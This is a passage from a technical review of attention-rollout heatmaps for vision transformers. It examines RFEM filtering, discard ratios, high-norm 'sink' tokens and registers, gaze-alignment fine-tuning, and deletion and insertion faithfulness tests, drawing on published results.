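RFEM does not fuse the heads at the start. It adds the identity matrix to each head's attention and multiplies the matrices through the layers separately for each head number: the first head of every layer, then the second head of every layer, and so on. This yields twelve finished rollout matrices. For each one, the method computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the entries, sets every entry of at least

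μ + Kσ

to 1, and sets the rest to 0. It then adds up the twelve results, weighting each by the largest value in that head's matrix before the filtering. A patch's final score is therefore the total weight of the heads in which it cleared the cutoff. Within one head, all the survivors count equally.

Multiplying head by head is questionable because each layer of a vision transformer mixes the outputs of all its heads before the next layer begins. The third head of layer 6 therefore has no special connection to the third head of layer 5. Keeping the heads separate avoids diluting the sharp ones, but RFEM covers only a small fraction of the routes through the network.

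The constant K plays a role similar to the discard ratio. Ayyar and colleagues tried values of −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on MexCulture, a set of photographs of Mexican buildings in four classes. Most measures gave the best results with K between about 0.5 and 1. Performance fell at −0.5, 1.5 and 2 on all the measures, both those that compare the map with human gaze and those that alter the image. They conclude that a low K lets in noise and a high K removes essential information. If attention scores followed a bell curve, a K of 0.5 would remove 69% of them, a K of 1 would remove 84% and a K of 2 would remove 98%. The real shares will be different because attention scores usually have a long upper tail.

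For the main comparison with plain rollout, Ayyar and colleagues used two datasets that record where people look. The first has eye-tracking data for 284 of the MexCulture photographs, from people who were trying to identify the architectural style, a task close to the classifier's own. The second is a set of 1,000 images from SALICON, which uses mouse pointing as a stand-in for gaze and has scenes with several objects.

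Four scores measure agreement with gaze, and higher is better for all of them. Similarity is the overlap between the heatmap and the gaze map after scaling each to a total of 1. Correlation is the linear correlation between the two maps. AUC measures how well the heatmap's ranking of pixels separates the places people looked at from the rest. NSS is the heatmap's average value at those places, in standard deviations above its mean. The insertion score tracks the class probability as pixels return to the image in order of their heatmap values, and higher is better. The deletion score tracks it as pixels leave the image in that order, and lower is better.

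| Score | MexCulture, rollout | MexCulture, RFEM | SALICON, rollout | SALICON, RFEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.647 ± 0.053 | 0.661 ± 0.055 | 0.647 ± 0.047 | 0.704 ± 0.05 |
| Correlation | 0.410 ± 0.173 | 0.450 ± 0.170 | 0.550 ± 0.093 | 0.603 ± 0.09 |
| AUC | 0.702 ± 0.192 | 0.773 ± 0.176 | 0.57 ± 0.15 | 0.581 ± 0.12 |
| NSS | 0.791 ± 0.758 | 1.01 ± 0.74 | 0.205 ± 0.51 | 0.205 ± 0.5 |
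| Insertion | 0.848 ± 0.090 | 0.867 ± 0.089 | 0.517 ± 0.033 | 0.518 ± 0.035 |
| Deletion | 0.345 ± 0.179 | 0.323 ± 0.169 | 0.324 ± 0.059 | 0.323 ± 0.058 |

On MexCulture, RFEM scores better on every metric, but by margins much smaller than the spread. For instance, the correlation with gaze rises by 0.04, while the spread is 0.17. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations across images. If so, the standard error of each mean correlation over 284 images is about 0.01, and the gain in correlation is probably not due to chance. The gain of 0.022 in deletion is less certain if it comes from the same 284 images. Since both methods ran on the same photographs, the difference between them on each photograph would be more informative than two separate averages.

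Filtering made the SALICON maps more plausible, in that they resembled the pointing data more closely, but did not measurably change their faithfulness, or how well they predict the model's behaviour. Similarity rose by 0.057, which is more than its spread, while insertion and deletion each changed by 0.001. Part of the gain in plausibility may come from contrast, because similarity depends on how concentrated a map is as well as on where its peaks lie. AUC, which depends only on the order of the pixels, rose by just 0.011. The deletion test may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference on these scenes, since all seven methods in the comparison scored between 0.312 and 0.325.

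Another perturbation score separates the methods more. One run deletes the lowest-scored pixels first, and a second deletes the highest-scored first. The score is the area under the first run's curve minus the area under the second's, so higher is better. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, RFEM scored 8.05 ± 1.37, which Ayyar and colleagues report beat plain rollout. A random map scored 0.02, and a blob in the centre of every image scored 1.26.

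Adding class information improved the maps more than filtering did. A variant called RFEM-Class adds it by weighting the attention by its gradients, as gradient attention rollout does. SAW, an older method, does the same without the filter. On MexCulture, the filter alone lowered plain rollout's deletion score from 0.345 to 0.323. The gradients alone lowered it to 0.296, more than twice the improvement, and both together lowered it to 0.282. On SALICON, the two-way deletion score was 0.075 ± 0.10 for RFEM and 0.30 ± 0.14 for RFEM-Class. If there is time for only one change, adding the gradients is the better way to get a more faithful map, though it is slower. Ayyar and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per image for RFEM, about the same as plain rollout, and 0.030 for RFEM-Class.

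None of this tests the discard ratio itself. RFEM filters after the multiplication, when the routes have already been added up. In the ten-route example, it would work from the totals of 0.30 and 0.20, so a high K would keep X, the patch that the discard step deletes. RFEM could therefore do well on images where discarding does badly. Its cutoff also adapts to the mean and spread of each head's matrix, while a discard ratio removes the same share of every layer whether the attention is sharp or flat. The K sweep shows that the cutoff matters within RFEM. But RFEM also keeps the heads separate, turns the surviving scores into ones and reweights the heads, so comparing it with plain rollout cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the cutoff.

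### Thresholds on other kinds of map

*Fusion-CAM* (2026) applies a denoising threshold to class activation maps, an older family of heatmaps that don't come from rollout. It measures how far the model's confidence falls when the model is given only the highlighted region, so a smaller drop is better. On ImageNet, the average drop was 13.73% with no threshold, 13.25% with a 10% threshold and 15.72% with a 50% threshold. The 50% threshold raised the drop by more than the 10% threshold lowered it. The drop was lowest at 10% on four of the six datasets, and at 20% and 30% on the other two. These thresholds aren't comparable with discard ratios because they act on a different kind of map, but the results count against assuming that heavy filtering helps more than light filtering.

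*Stitch* (2025) studied single attention heads in image generators. It generated 80 pictures of named objects, tried seven attention thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99, and compared the surviving region with an outline of the object from the segmentation model SAM. Each head had its own best threshold. For the head chosen in the generator FLUX, the region covered 92% of the object, and the overlap between region and outline was 62% of their combined area. These heads link words to image regions, and *Stitch* chose them because they matched objects well, so the figures are weak evidence about a typical head in a classifier. The variation between heads matters here because a discard ratio applies one setting to a matrix that already blends twelve heads, and repeats it in every layer.

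### Choosing a ratio automatically

PnPXAI's optimiser could in principle replace the guessed default of 0.9 with a discard ratio chosen by measurement, because it keeps the settings that score best on a chosen metric. It can also tune the ratio for PnPXAI's version of Chefer and colleagues' gradient-based method, which also defaults to 0.9.

The developers' tuning experiments, listed with their code in OpenXAIProject's *pnpxai-experiments*, do not include rollout. The image experiments use ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, convolutional networks that have no attention matrices. The study of how much the settings matter tests a full grid of settings on 128 ImageNet images, but for four other explanation methods. The single-image experiments use the AbPC metric, which compares deleting the most relevant pixels first with deleting the least relevant first, as does the two-way deletion score that Ayyar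 and colleagues used.

If rollout were tuned in the same way, the optimiser would select the best of 120 maps for each image by deletion score. That score would overstate the map's quality, because the best of 120 scores partly reflects chance. A fair test would choose the ratio on one set of images and report its score on another. Tuning each image separately would also make the maps hard to compare, since a patch could appear in one map and not in another only because their ratios differed.

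### The missing sweep

No published study appears to score rollout maps at a range of discard ratios. The evidence for particular ratios is example pictures, such as those in *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*. The Dutch study reran Gildenblat's example, tested one image of its own, and described the map at 90% as "more crisp and informative", but then used 80% for its analysis.

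A simple sweep would settle the matter. Researchers could run DeiT-Tiny and ViT-Base on a few thousand ImageNet photographs and compute maps for each photograph at discard ratios from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, then at 0.95 and 0.99, under all three kinds of head fusion. They would need to normalise the rows correctly, because otherwise the sweep would partly measure the column error. They would score each map on its overlap with object outlines or gaze, score it again using deletion and insertion, and report how each photograph's scores changed from those of its own map at ratio 0.

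Deletion and insertion suit this purpose because they depend only on the order of the patches, so higher contrast alone cannot improve them. Any gain at 0.9 would have to come from a better order. The sweep should also record the average m in every layer, the number of patches with a positive score, and how often the map is undefined.

Two controls would show where a gain comes from. The first would remove the same number of entries from each layer at random. If that worked as well as removing the weakest entries, the gain would not depend on their weakness. The second would keep every entry but scale each row so that it sums to m, the attention weight the row keeps at the ratio under test. The residual path would then have the same weight as it does after discarding. If the scaled maps did as well as maps made with discarding, the gain would come from shorter routes, and researchers could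 get it by changing the residual weight without deleting any entries.

A planted-noise test would provide a region known to contain nothing, which ordinary photographs lack. Chung and Laletin built one for the CLS token's attention in the last layer. They placed a 100 by 100 square of random pixels at a random position in each photograph, matching the original's colour statistics. As they varied their threshold, they measured the share of attention removed inside the square (sensitivity) and the share kept outside it (specificity). To set the threshold, they feed the model an image of pure noise, record the resulting attention scores, and zero the scores in the real image that don't stand out from these. The number of scores removed can therefore differ from image to image, whereas a discard ratio of 0.9 removes 90% of the entries even from a layer that contains no noise.

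Their test would need two changes to work for the discard ratio. It treats everything outside the square of static as signal, including empty sky. It also excludes photographs in which attention to the square differed strongly from the noise baseline, which can happen because static looks nothing like its surroundings. A sweep of the discard ratio would have to include the photographs in which static attracts strong attention, because they are the hardest cases for a rule that keeps the strongest weights.

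## Do the highlighted regions match objects or human gaze?

Discarding weak attention makes sense if strong attention marks the meaningful parts of an image. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing attention maps with object outlines and with records of where people look. The main tests used attention from a single layer, or rollout without a discard step, so they provide evidence about the assumption more than about any particular discard ratio.

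### Object masks from DINO's attention

The best evidence that highlighted regions match objects comes from vision transformers trained without labels using a method called DINO. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which feeds different crops of one photograph to two copies of a network. The student copy learns to reproduce the output of the teacher copy, whose weights are a running average of the student's. In the paper's example pictures, the CLS token's attention in the last layer follows the outlines of objects, and different heads attend to different objects or parts.

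To measure this, Caron and colleagues took the CLS token's attention in the last layer, kept the largest weights that together made up 60% of the total, and used the corresponding patches as a mask. They compared the masks with the object outlines in PASCAL VOC12, a standard set of annotated photographs. The score is the area where the mask and object overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

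| ViT-Small model | Random weights | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8-pixel patches | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

A network with random weights scores about 22 because a large mask overlaps most objects by chance. DINO scores more than 20 points higher. If mask and object were the same size, a score of 45.9 would mean that 63% of each lay inside the other. The network trained with labels scores only 5 points above the random one with the larger patches and 2 points above it with the smaller ones. It most resembles the classifiers that people usually explain with rollout, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for DINO than for those classifiers that highlighted regions match objects.

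Other methods of training without labels do as well as DINO. In the same test, MoCo-v2 scored 46.3, SwAV 46.8 and BYOL 47.8. The appendix with these scores gives the threshold as 80%, but it repeats results that the main text gives for 60%, so one of the two percentages is probably a mistake. *ViTAMINS* (2026) also finds, by visual inspection, that last-layer attention separates foreground from background in several self-supervised models.

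In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) repeated the 60% test at every layer of six ViT-Base models, each trained differently, and scored the best head in each layer. In all six, the overlap with objects levelled off around layers 3 to 6. It then dropped around the middle of the network in two of them, the model trained with labels and CLIP, which learns from image captions. From there on, their attention formed sparse patterns that recurred across heads and layers and had no apparent spatial meaning. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the later layers no longer process the layout of the scene and instead compute the final answer.

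This could be a problem for the discard step, which favours layers with concentrated attention. If the sparse late patterns are more concentrated than the earlier attention to objects, discarding will increase the influence of the layers that match objects worst. Walmer and colleagues did not compute rollout, so this remains a prediction.

### A share of the attention or a share of the entries

DINO's 60% and a discard ratio of 0.9 are percentages of different things. DINO keeps as many patches as it takes to reach 60% of the attention in one row, whereas a discard ratio of 0.9 removes the weakest 90% of entries in a whole layer, whatever share of the attention they hold.

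In the earlier example row, ten patches have weights of 0.04 each, which add up to 40% of the attention, and the other 187 tokens have about 0.0032 each. DINO's rule keeps entries until they reach 60% of the attention, so it keeps the ten patches and 63 of the weaker entries. If every row in the layer looked like this, a discard ratio of 0.9 would keep about 20 entries per row, with 43% of the attention. DINO's rule would keep 119 of the 197 entries in a perfectly even row, but only one entry in a row where a single patch holds 70% of the attention.

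DINO's rule also always keeps some weights in the CLS row, while a cutoff for the whole layer can remove them all. It acts on one head in one layer, with no multiplication afterwards, so it cannot change the order of the patches as the discard step can. The DINO result therefore supports only the claim that, in the last layer of some models, the strongest weights of the best head tend to lie on objects, which is narrower than the claim behind vit-explain.

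### Rollout compared with object outlines

Chefer and colleagues tested rollout without a discard step on a ViT-Base classifier. They used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs from 445 categories with outlined objects. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that a map correctly labels as object or background when every pixel above the map's mean counts as object. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how much the regions overlap, as in the DINO test, and mean average precision (mAP) scores the map without a cutoff.

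| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 73.5 | 55.4 | 84.8 |
| Last-layer attention | 67.8 | 46.4 | 80.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.4 | 40.8 | 71.6 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 79.7 | 62.0 | 86.0 |

Rollout scores 9 points higher in mIoU than last-layer attention, which fits Walmer and colleagues' finding that a classifier's earlier layers match objects better than its last ones. Rollout scores lower than Chefer and colleagues' own method, which combines attention gradients with relevance scores passed back from the output. When they restricted that method to the last layer, it still reached an mIoU of 59.9, so most of its advantage comes from the gradients and relevance scores, not from tracing attention through the layers.

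Rollout trails their method by 6.5 points of mIoU but only 1.3 points of mAP. It may therefore rank the pixels nearly as well and score lower on mIoU mostly because the mean is a poor cutoff for a hazy map. If so, a discard step could raise mIoU by changing the contrast, without locating the object any better. A test of discard ratios should report mAP too.

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, which makes all of these scores easier to achieve. When Walmer and colleagues averaged DINO's CLS attention over 5,000 photographs, they got a blob in the centre. A fixed central blob would overlap many objects without using the image, so it would be a harder baseline to beat than random weights, but the comparisons above don't include one.

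### High-norm tokens

The strongest evidence against the idea that strong attention marks meaningful regions came from DINOv2, the successor to DINO. Its attention maps have isolated bright spots, often in plain background, while DINO's maps are clean. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the spots to patch tokens with an unusually large norm (vector length). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had one above 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They occurred at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, and more often near the border of the picture than in the centre.

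Darcet and colleagues then tested what the tokens contain by training linear classifiers on one token at a time. The classifiers identified the patch's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% from a high-norm one. High-norm tokens did better on recognising types of aircraft, a task that needs information about the whole object. Accuracy was 17.1% from an ordinary token and 79.1% from a high-norm one, close to the CLS token's 87.3%.

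They propose that a large network learns which patches add little, drops the local content of those tokens and reuses them to store information about the whole image. When the CLS token attends to such a token, it may be collecting a useful summary, but the heatmap assigns the score to the token's original patch of wall or sky. This could be one reason maps of street scenes sometimes highlight empty sky.

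Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but also in Base and Large versions of OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (which learns from labels). Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found them in smaller models too, including the Small version of DeiT-III, with the exception of DINO and the smaller DINOv2 models. The Base version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as the much larger Huge version. A small model doesn't guarantee a clean map, so anyone using DeiT-Tiny, the default in vit-explain, would need to check it directly.

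Measuring the norms may not be enough for that check. In the Large version of DINOv2, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches with ordinary norms that still drew very strong attention from the CLS token. They also note that nobody has fully explained why the high-norm tokens form.

### Why the discard step keeps them

High-norm tokens are few but attract much attention, so a rule that keeps the largest entries will tend to keep the links to them. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes such patches as "attention sinks" that receive disproportionate attention from other tokens across many images.

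Suppose that five of an image's 196 patches, about 2.5%, are sinks, and that every token gives each sink a weight of 0.1. The other 192 tokens share the remaining half of each row, at about 0.0026 each. A discard ratio of 0.9 keeps all 985 links to the sinks and about 15 weak links per row, which raises the sinks' share of the attention from 50% to 93%. At a ratio of 0.975, only 971 links remain, all of them to sinks.

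Plain rollout partly corrects for sinks because it traces each token back to the patches it drew on earlier. If a token becomes a sink after six layers, most of the score it receives later can pass back to other patches, including those on the object. With an even split between attention and the residual path, the residual path alone keeps only 1.6% of that score on the original background patch (0.5⁶). If discarding leaves the token's row with 30% of its attention in each of the six layers, the residual path keeps 21% there. Discarding can therefore make a bright background spot even brighter, both by favouring the links to the sink and by leaving more of the sink's score on its original patch.

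The weights in this example are invented, and a real image may have weaker sinks. But the example shows that background spots can remain at any discard ratio below 1, and that raising the ratio is the wrong way to remove them.

### Moving the bright spots

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found how to control where the spots appear. In the Base version of OpenCLIP, high-norm tokens form in the MLP block of layer 6, and the CLS token attends strongly to them immediately afterward. Averaging over 1,000 images, Jiang and colleagues found fewer than ten neurons in that block with consistently high activations on these tokens.

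They then picked similar neurons in the layers before layer 6. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the CLS token's strong attention both moved to the chosen patch. The researchers could also arrange the spots in the shape of a heart. The location of a very bright spot can therefore depend on a few MLP neurons, which rollout leaves out, and have little to do with the patch's content.

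In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used photographs of objects with a misleading word written on them. CLIP chose the written word over the object in 50.5% of cases. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text in the image (7.6%). They attribute this to a patch losing its local information when its token takes on the high norm. If attention followed the norm here as it did in OpenCLIP, a heatmap would highlight the text most strongly even though the text had almost stopped affecting the answer.

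To fix this, Darcet and colleagues trained the model with extra tokens called registers. The high norms moved into the registers, and the bright spots disappeared from the image. The patch features of DINOv2 and DeiT-III also became more useful for finding objects. With LOST, an algorithm that locates an object without labels, DINOv2 found the right box in 55.4% of the PASCAL VOC 2007 images, up from 35.3%. DeiT-III improved from 11.7% to 27.1%, but OpenCLIP fell from 38.8% to 37.1%.

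Jiang and colleagues achieved much the same effect without retraining by adding one blank token to a trained model and moving the high norms into it. They tested the resulting last-layer attention maps on ImageNet-Segmentation.

| Model | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.6 | 38.3 | 80.6 |
| DINOv2, trained with registers | 91.4 | 33.9 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2, register added afterwards | 87.6 | 38.9 | 81.1 |
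| OpenCLIP | 76.0 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| OpenCLIP, register added afterwards | 74.2 | 40.0 | 82.1 |

A map can look much better without matching the objects more closely. OpenCLIP gained 5.3 points of mIoU, but DINOv2 gained only 0.6. The DINOv2 model trained with registers had cleaner maps but scored 4.4 points lower than the original, although it was trained separately and may differ in other ways.

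The sinks are also useful to the model. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons in OpenCLIP, accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%, but moving the neurons' activity into an extra token left accuracy unchanged. Erasing the bright spots from a heatmap would therefore make it look more plausible while hiding tokens that the model needs. Registers have a milder form of the same problem. *Attention Sink in Transformers* points out that they relocate the sinks rather than remove them. A heatmap that shows only image patches therefore leaves out whatever the CLS token draws from the registers.

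### Background bias without high-norm tokens

Registers don't remove every tendency to favour the background. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) compared each of the network's final patch tokens with its overall representation of the image, which in a vision transformer is usually the CLS token. They then counted how often the most similar patch lay inside the box around the object. It did so in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer trained with labels and 68.4% for ResNet, a convolutional network. Adding registers to the vision transformer removed the high norms, but the figure was still only 41.5%. In OpenCLIP, the figure fell from 39.8% to 37.6% with registers.

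These scores measure similarity, not attention, so they aren't results for rollout. They do suggest that information about the object spreads into the background tokens. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the combination of training with one label per image, which doesn't push the network to keep the information in place, and attention that can reach every patch. When they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small, the top patch fell inside the box in 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%, but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

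### Training rollout maps to match human gaze

Filters such as RFEM raise agreement with human gaze by changing how the map is computed, but changing the model can also raise it. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (April 2026), Ethan Knights fine-tuned a ViT-Base classifier so that its rollout maps, made without a discard step, resembled human attention maps. The human data came from SALICON's mouse-pointing records for 10,000 training images and 5,000 test images.

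Knights updated only the network's attention weights, about a third of its parameters. The training loss gave equal weight to two penalties, one for differences between the rollout map and the human map for the same image, and one for any change in the final state of the CLS token. Knights also trained a control model on shuffled data, pairing each image with the human map for a different one. Since people tend to look near the middle of any picture, the control helps separate a general preference for the centre from attention to the content of a particular image.

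The tuned model matched the human maps better than both the original and the control on all five measures, and its correlation with the human map rose for every test image. The original model gave slightly more attention per pixel to large objects than to small ones. Tuning reversed this, moving the difference in favour of small objects from −0.007 to 0.009, compared with 0.030 for people.

However, the maps stayed diffuse. Their average entropy fell from 15.42 to 15.38 bits, compared with 14.99 for the human maps. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, these values are equivalent to an even spread over about 87%, 85% and 65% of the picture, respectively.

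Tuning hardly changed accuracy when Knights compared the original and tuned models on ImageNet, a distorted version of ImageNet, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Bayes factors favoured equal accuracy by 222 to 1, 243 to 1 and 89 to 1, respectively. The result did not extend to a ResNet with Grad-CAM maps, where a similar procedure reduced agreement with people and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

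Knights argues that the tuned model is easier to interpret, because psychological ideas that explain human gaze now also describe its attention. That may be true of its attention maps. But the loss trained the model to produce a different map while keeping the same final CLS state, and the fine-tuning nearly achieved both. Since two models can evidently classify about equally well while their rollout maps agree with people to different degrees, better agreement is weak evidence that a model classifies for better reasons.

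The tuned model may take its information from different patches and still reach the same answers, since most photographs contain more than one clue to the class. Alternatively, the map may have changed while the model's dependence on each patch stayed the same. This is possible because fine-tuning could also change the value vectors, which rollout ignores. Covering the newly highlighted patches and comparing the effect on both models would help distinguish these explanations. Knights tested accuracy on whole images, which can't distinguish them.

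Knights considers a related objection, that the model may only have learned to imitate where people look, and replies that the training never specifically rewarded a preference for animals and people or for small objects. But the human maps already contain those preferences, so a model whose maps are trained to resemble them would pick up the preferences without any deeper change in how it recognises things.

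### Agreement and dependence

Overlap with an object outline or a gaze map shows where attention lies, which is enough for some purposes. For example, someone who wants a rough object mask without paying for labels can use DINO's attention whether or not it explains anything about the model. Overlap can mislead as a test of whether a map explains a prediction, because a map may match the outline or gaze map but not explain the prediction, or the reverse.

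In the ferry example, the map matches the object but the prediction depends on the date stamp. A perfectly faithful map would highlight the stamp and score close to zero for overlap with the ferry.

In Shi and colleagues' classifier, the patches most similar to the CLS token were mainly background. Covering more than half of each image, starting with the most similar patches, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Covering 70% of the image, starting with the least similar patches, cut accuracy by up to 60%. These tests revealed that the classifier depended heavily on regions the similarity map scored low, which the map alone did not show.

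## Do the highlighted regions affect the prediction?

Shi and colleagues found out what their classifier depended on by covering parts of each image and measuring the accuracy. Deletion and insertion, the two usual tests of faithfulness, work in much the same way. Researchers who have applied these tests to attention rollout disagree about how well it performs, partly because they used different images, compared rollout with different methods and covered the patches in different ways. None of them reports a discard ratio, so their results are mostly about plain rollout.

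### How deletion and insertion work

In the deletion and insertion tests, a program goes through the patches from highest to lowest heatmap score and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. Deletion removes the patches from the whole image, usually by painting over them, and insertion adds them to a blank one. If the map is faithful, the probability falls early in deletion and rises early in insertion.

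These invented curves compare a good map with a random order:

| Share of patches removed or added | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, good map | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.265 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.535 |
| Insertion, good map | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
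| Insertion, random order | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.535 |

The score is the area under the curve. In the first row, the strip from 0% to 20% has an area of 0.2 × (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.14, and all five strips add up to 0.265.

If both tests cover patches in the same way, a random map gets about the same area in each, because removing a random 20% of the patches leaves a random 80%, which is also what insertion shows at the 80% mark. Insertion minus deletion is therefore about zero for a random map, while for the good map it is 0.41. This difference is useful because each area also depends on how confident the network is. A deletion score of 0.4 may be good for one network and no better than chance for another. The difference equals the two-way deletion score that Ayyar and colleagues used for RFEM, since removing the lowest-scored patches first produces the same images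 as insertion, in reverse order.

### Wafer maps and product photographs

Rollout's best result comes from semiconductor inspection. Jia and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on wafer maps, 64 by 64 pixel diagrams of a silicon disc that show which chips failed testing. The network sorts the maps into nine classes, such as a ring of failures at the edge or a cluster in the centre. The researchers deleted pixels by setting them to zero, the value that wafer maps use for the empty background. They computed rollout without discarding any attention weights.

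| Method, same network, 198 wafer maps | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 |
| Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| Random order | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |

Removing the 5% of pixels that rollout scored highest lowered the class probability by 0.36 on average. Rollout, which traces attention through all the layers, also did better than last-layer attention. Over three training runs, its deletion score averaged 0.211, compared with 0.367 for last-layer attention (lower is better).

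RISE did much better than rollout. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores each region by the probability the network gives the class when that region is visible. The test uses the same kind of masking, which gives RISE an advantage. Still, its score shows that rollout ranked many of the important pixels too low. RISE runs the network 4,000 times per image, compared with once for rollout.

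The comparison with Grad-CAM is less informative than it looks. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last layer, and their example heatmap for this network is blank, which they consider normal for a network without convolutions. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) point to a more specific cause in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. The classifier uses only the CLS token, so the final patch tokens receive no gradient, and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier point in the last block. If the heatmaps for most of the wafer maps were also blank, the deletion order was arbitrary, which would explain why Grad-CAM scored so close to random.

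Jia and colleagues also tested the methods on photographs of manufactured products, using a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to distinguish defective items from good ones. On 200 defective items, rollout had a deletion score of 0.770 (lower is better), compared with 0.857 for last-layer attention and 0.656 for RISE. But rollout overlapped the outlines of the defects about twice as well as RISE did, scoring 0.244 against 0.116. They interpret this as a map highlighting the defect without ranking the pixels that the model uses.

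That may be right, but the deletion scores for these photographs are suspect. When the researchers gave RISE a finer grid of masks, its deletion score on 50 photographs rose to 0.989. With 20 steps, a curve that stayed at 1 until the end and then dropped to zero would have an area of only 0.975. So the network must still have put photographs in their original class after every pixel was blanked out, and for most of them that class was presumably "defective". The network may treat blanked-out pixels as damage, in which case deletion adds evidence for the class while it removes the original evidence. On insertion, rollout did better than RISE, scoring 0.855 against 0.792.

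### Scenes with two objects

Rollout does worse when compared with methods that use the class. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) tested four methods on ViT-Base by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time. They used ImageNet, where most photographs have one main subject, and VOC and COCO scenes containing two classes. They measured the two-way score, so a random map should get about zero.

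| Images | Attention rollout | LRP | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

LRP passes relevance scores back from the output through the layers. AGCAM and BiCAM combine attention with class gradients. BiCAM, Su and Luo's own method, multiplies each attention weight in the CLS row by its class gradient, as gradient attention rollout does. It then adds the layers together, whereas rollout multiplies them, and it keeps negative results as evidence against the class.

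Plain rollout gives the same map for the elephant and the zebra in the earlier photograph. If half of its top patches lie on the zebra, removing those patches does not lower the probability of "elephant" and may raise it, because the competing animal is gone. The deletion areas fit this explanation. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.205 and BiCAM 0.165, a gap of 0.04. On the two-class VOC scenes, they scored 0.714 and 0.469, a gap about six times as large.

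Su and Luo don't mention a discard step for rollout, and adding one probably wouldn't close this gap. A higher discard ratio might leave only the zebra on the map. The map would then explain "zebra" better but be useless for explaining "elephant", so the average over both classes wouldn't necessarily improve.

The wafer results and the two-object results are compatible. Rollout beat a random order in both. On the wafer maps, it was compared with last-layer attention, a Grad-CAM that may have been blank, and RISE, which beat rollout. On the two-object photographs, it was compared with three methods that all used the class, and all three beat rollout. The wafer maps also suited rollout because each has a single class, the evidence for that class is often compact, and zero actually means that nothing is there.

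### Gradient attention rollout on medical images

Gradient attention rollout is computed for a specific class, so it should avoid the problem with two objects. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compared it with Grad-CAM on four networks, using 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images.

| Images and network | Deletion, gradient rollout | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, gradient rollout | Insertion, Grad-CAM |
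|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ViT | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Blood cells, DeiT | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Blood cells, DINO | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Blood cells, Swin | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Ultrasound, ViT | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Ultrasound, DeiT | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Ultrasound, DINO | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Ultrasound, Swin | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

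In Barekatain and Glocker's 16 comparisons, Grad-CAM wins ten, gradient rollout wins five and one is a tie. Gradient rollout has the better deletion score for ViT and Swin on both kinds of image. These results don't support their conclusion that Grad-CAM consistently outperforms gradient rollout across all four networks.

Three of its five wins are for Swin, and these are hard to interpret. Swin has no CLS token and restricts attention to small windows, so there is no global path to trace. Both Jia and colleagues and Nishankar and colleagues exclude Swin from their rollout tests for this reason. Barekatain and Glocker don't explain how they adapted the method to Swin.

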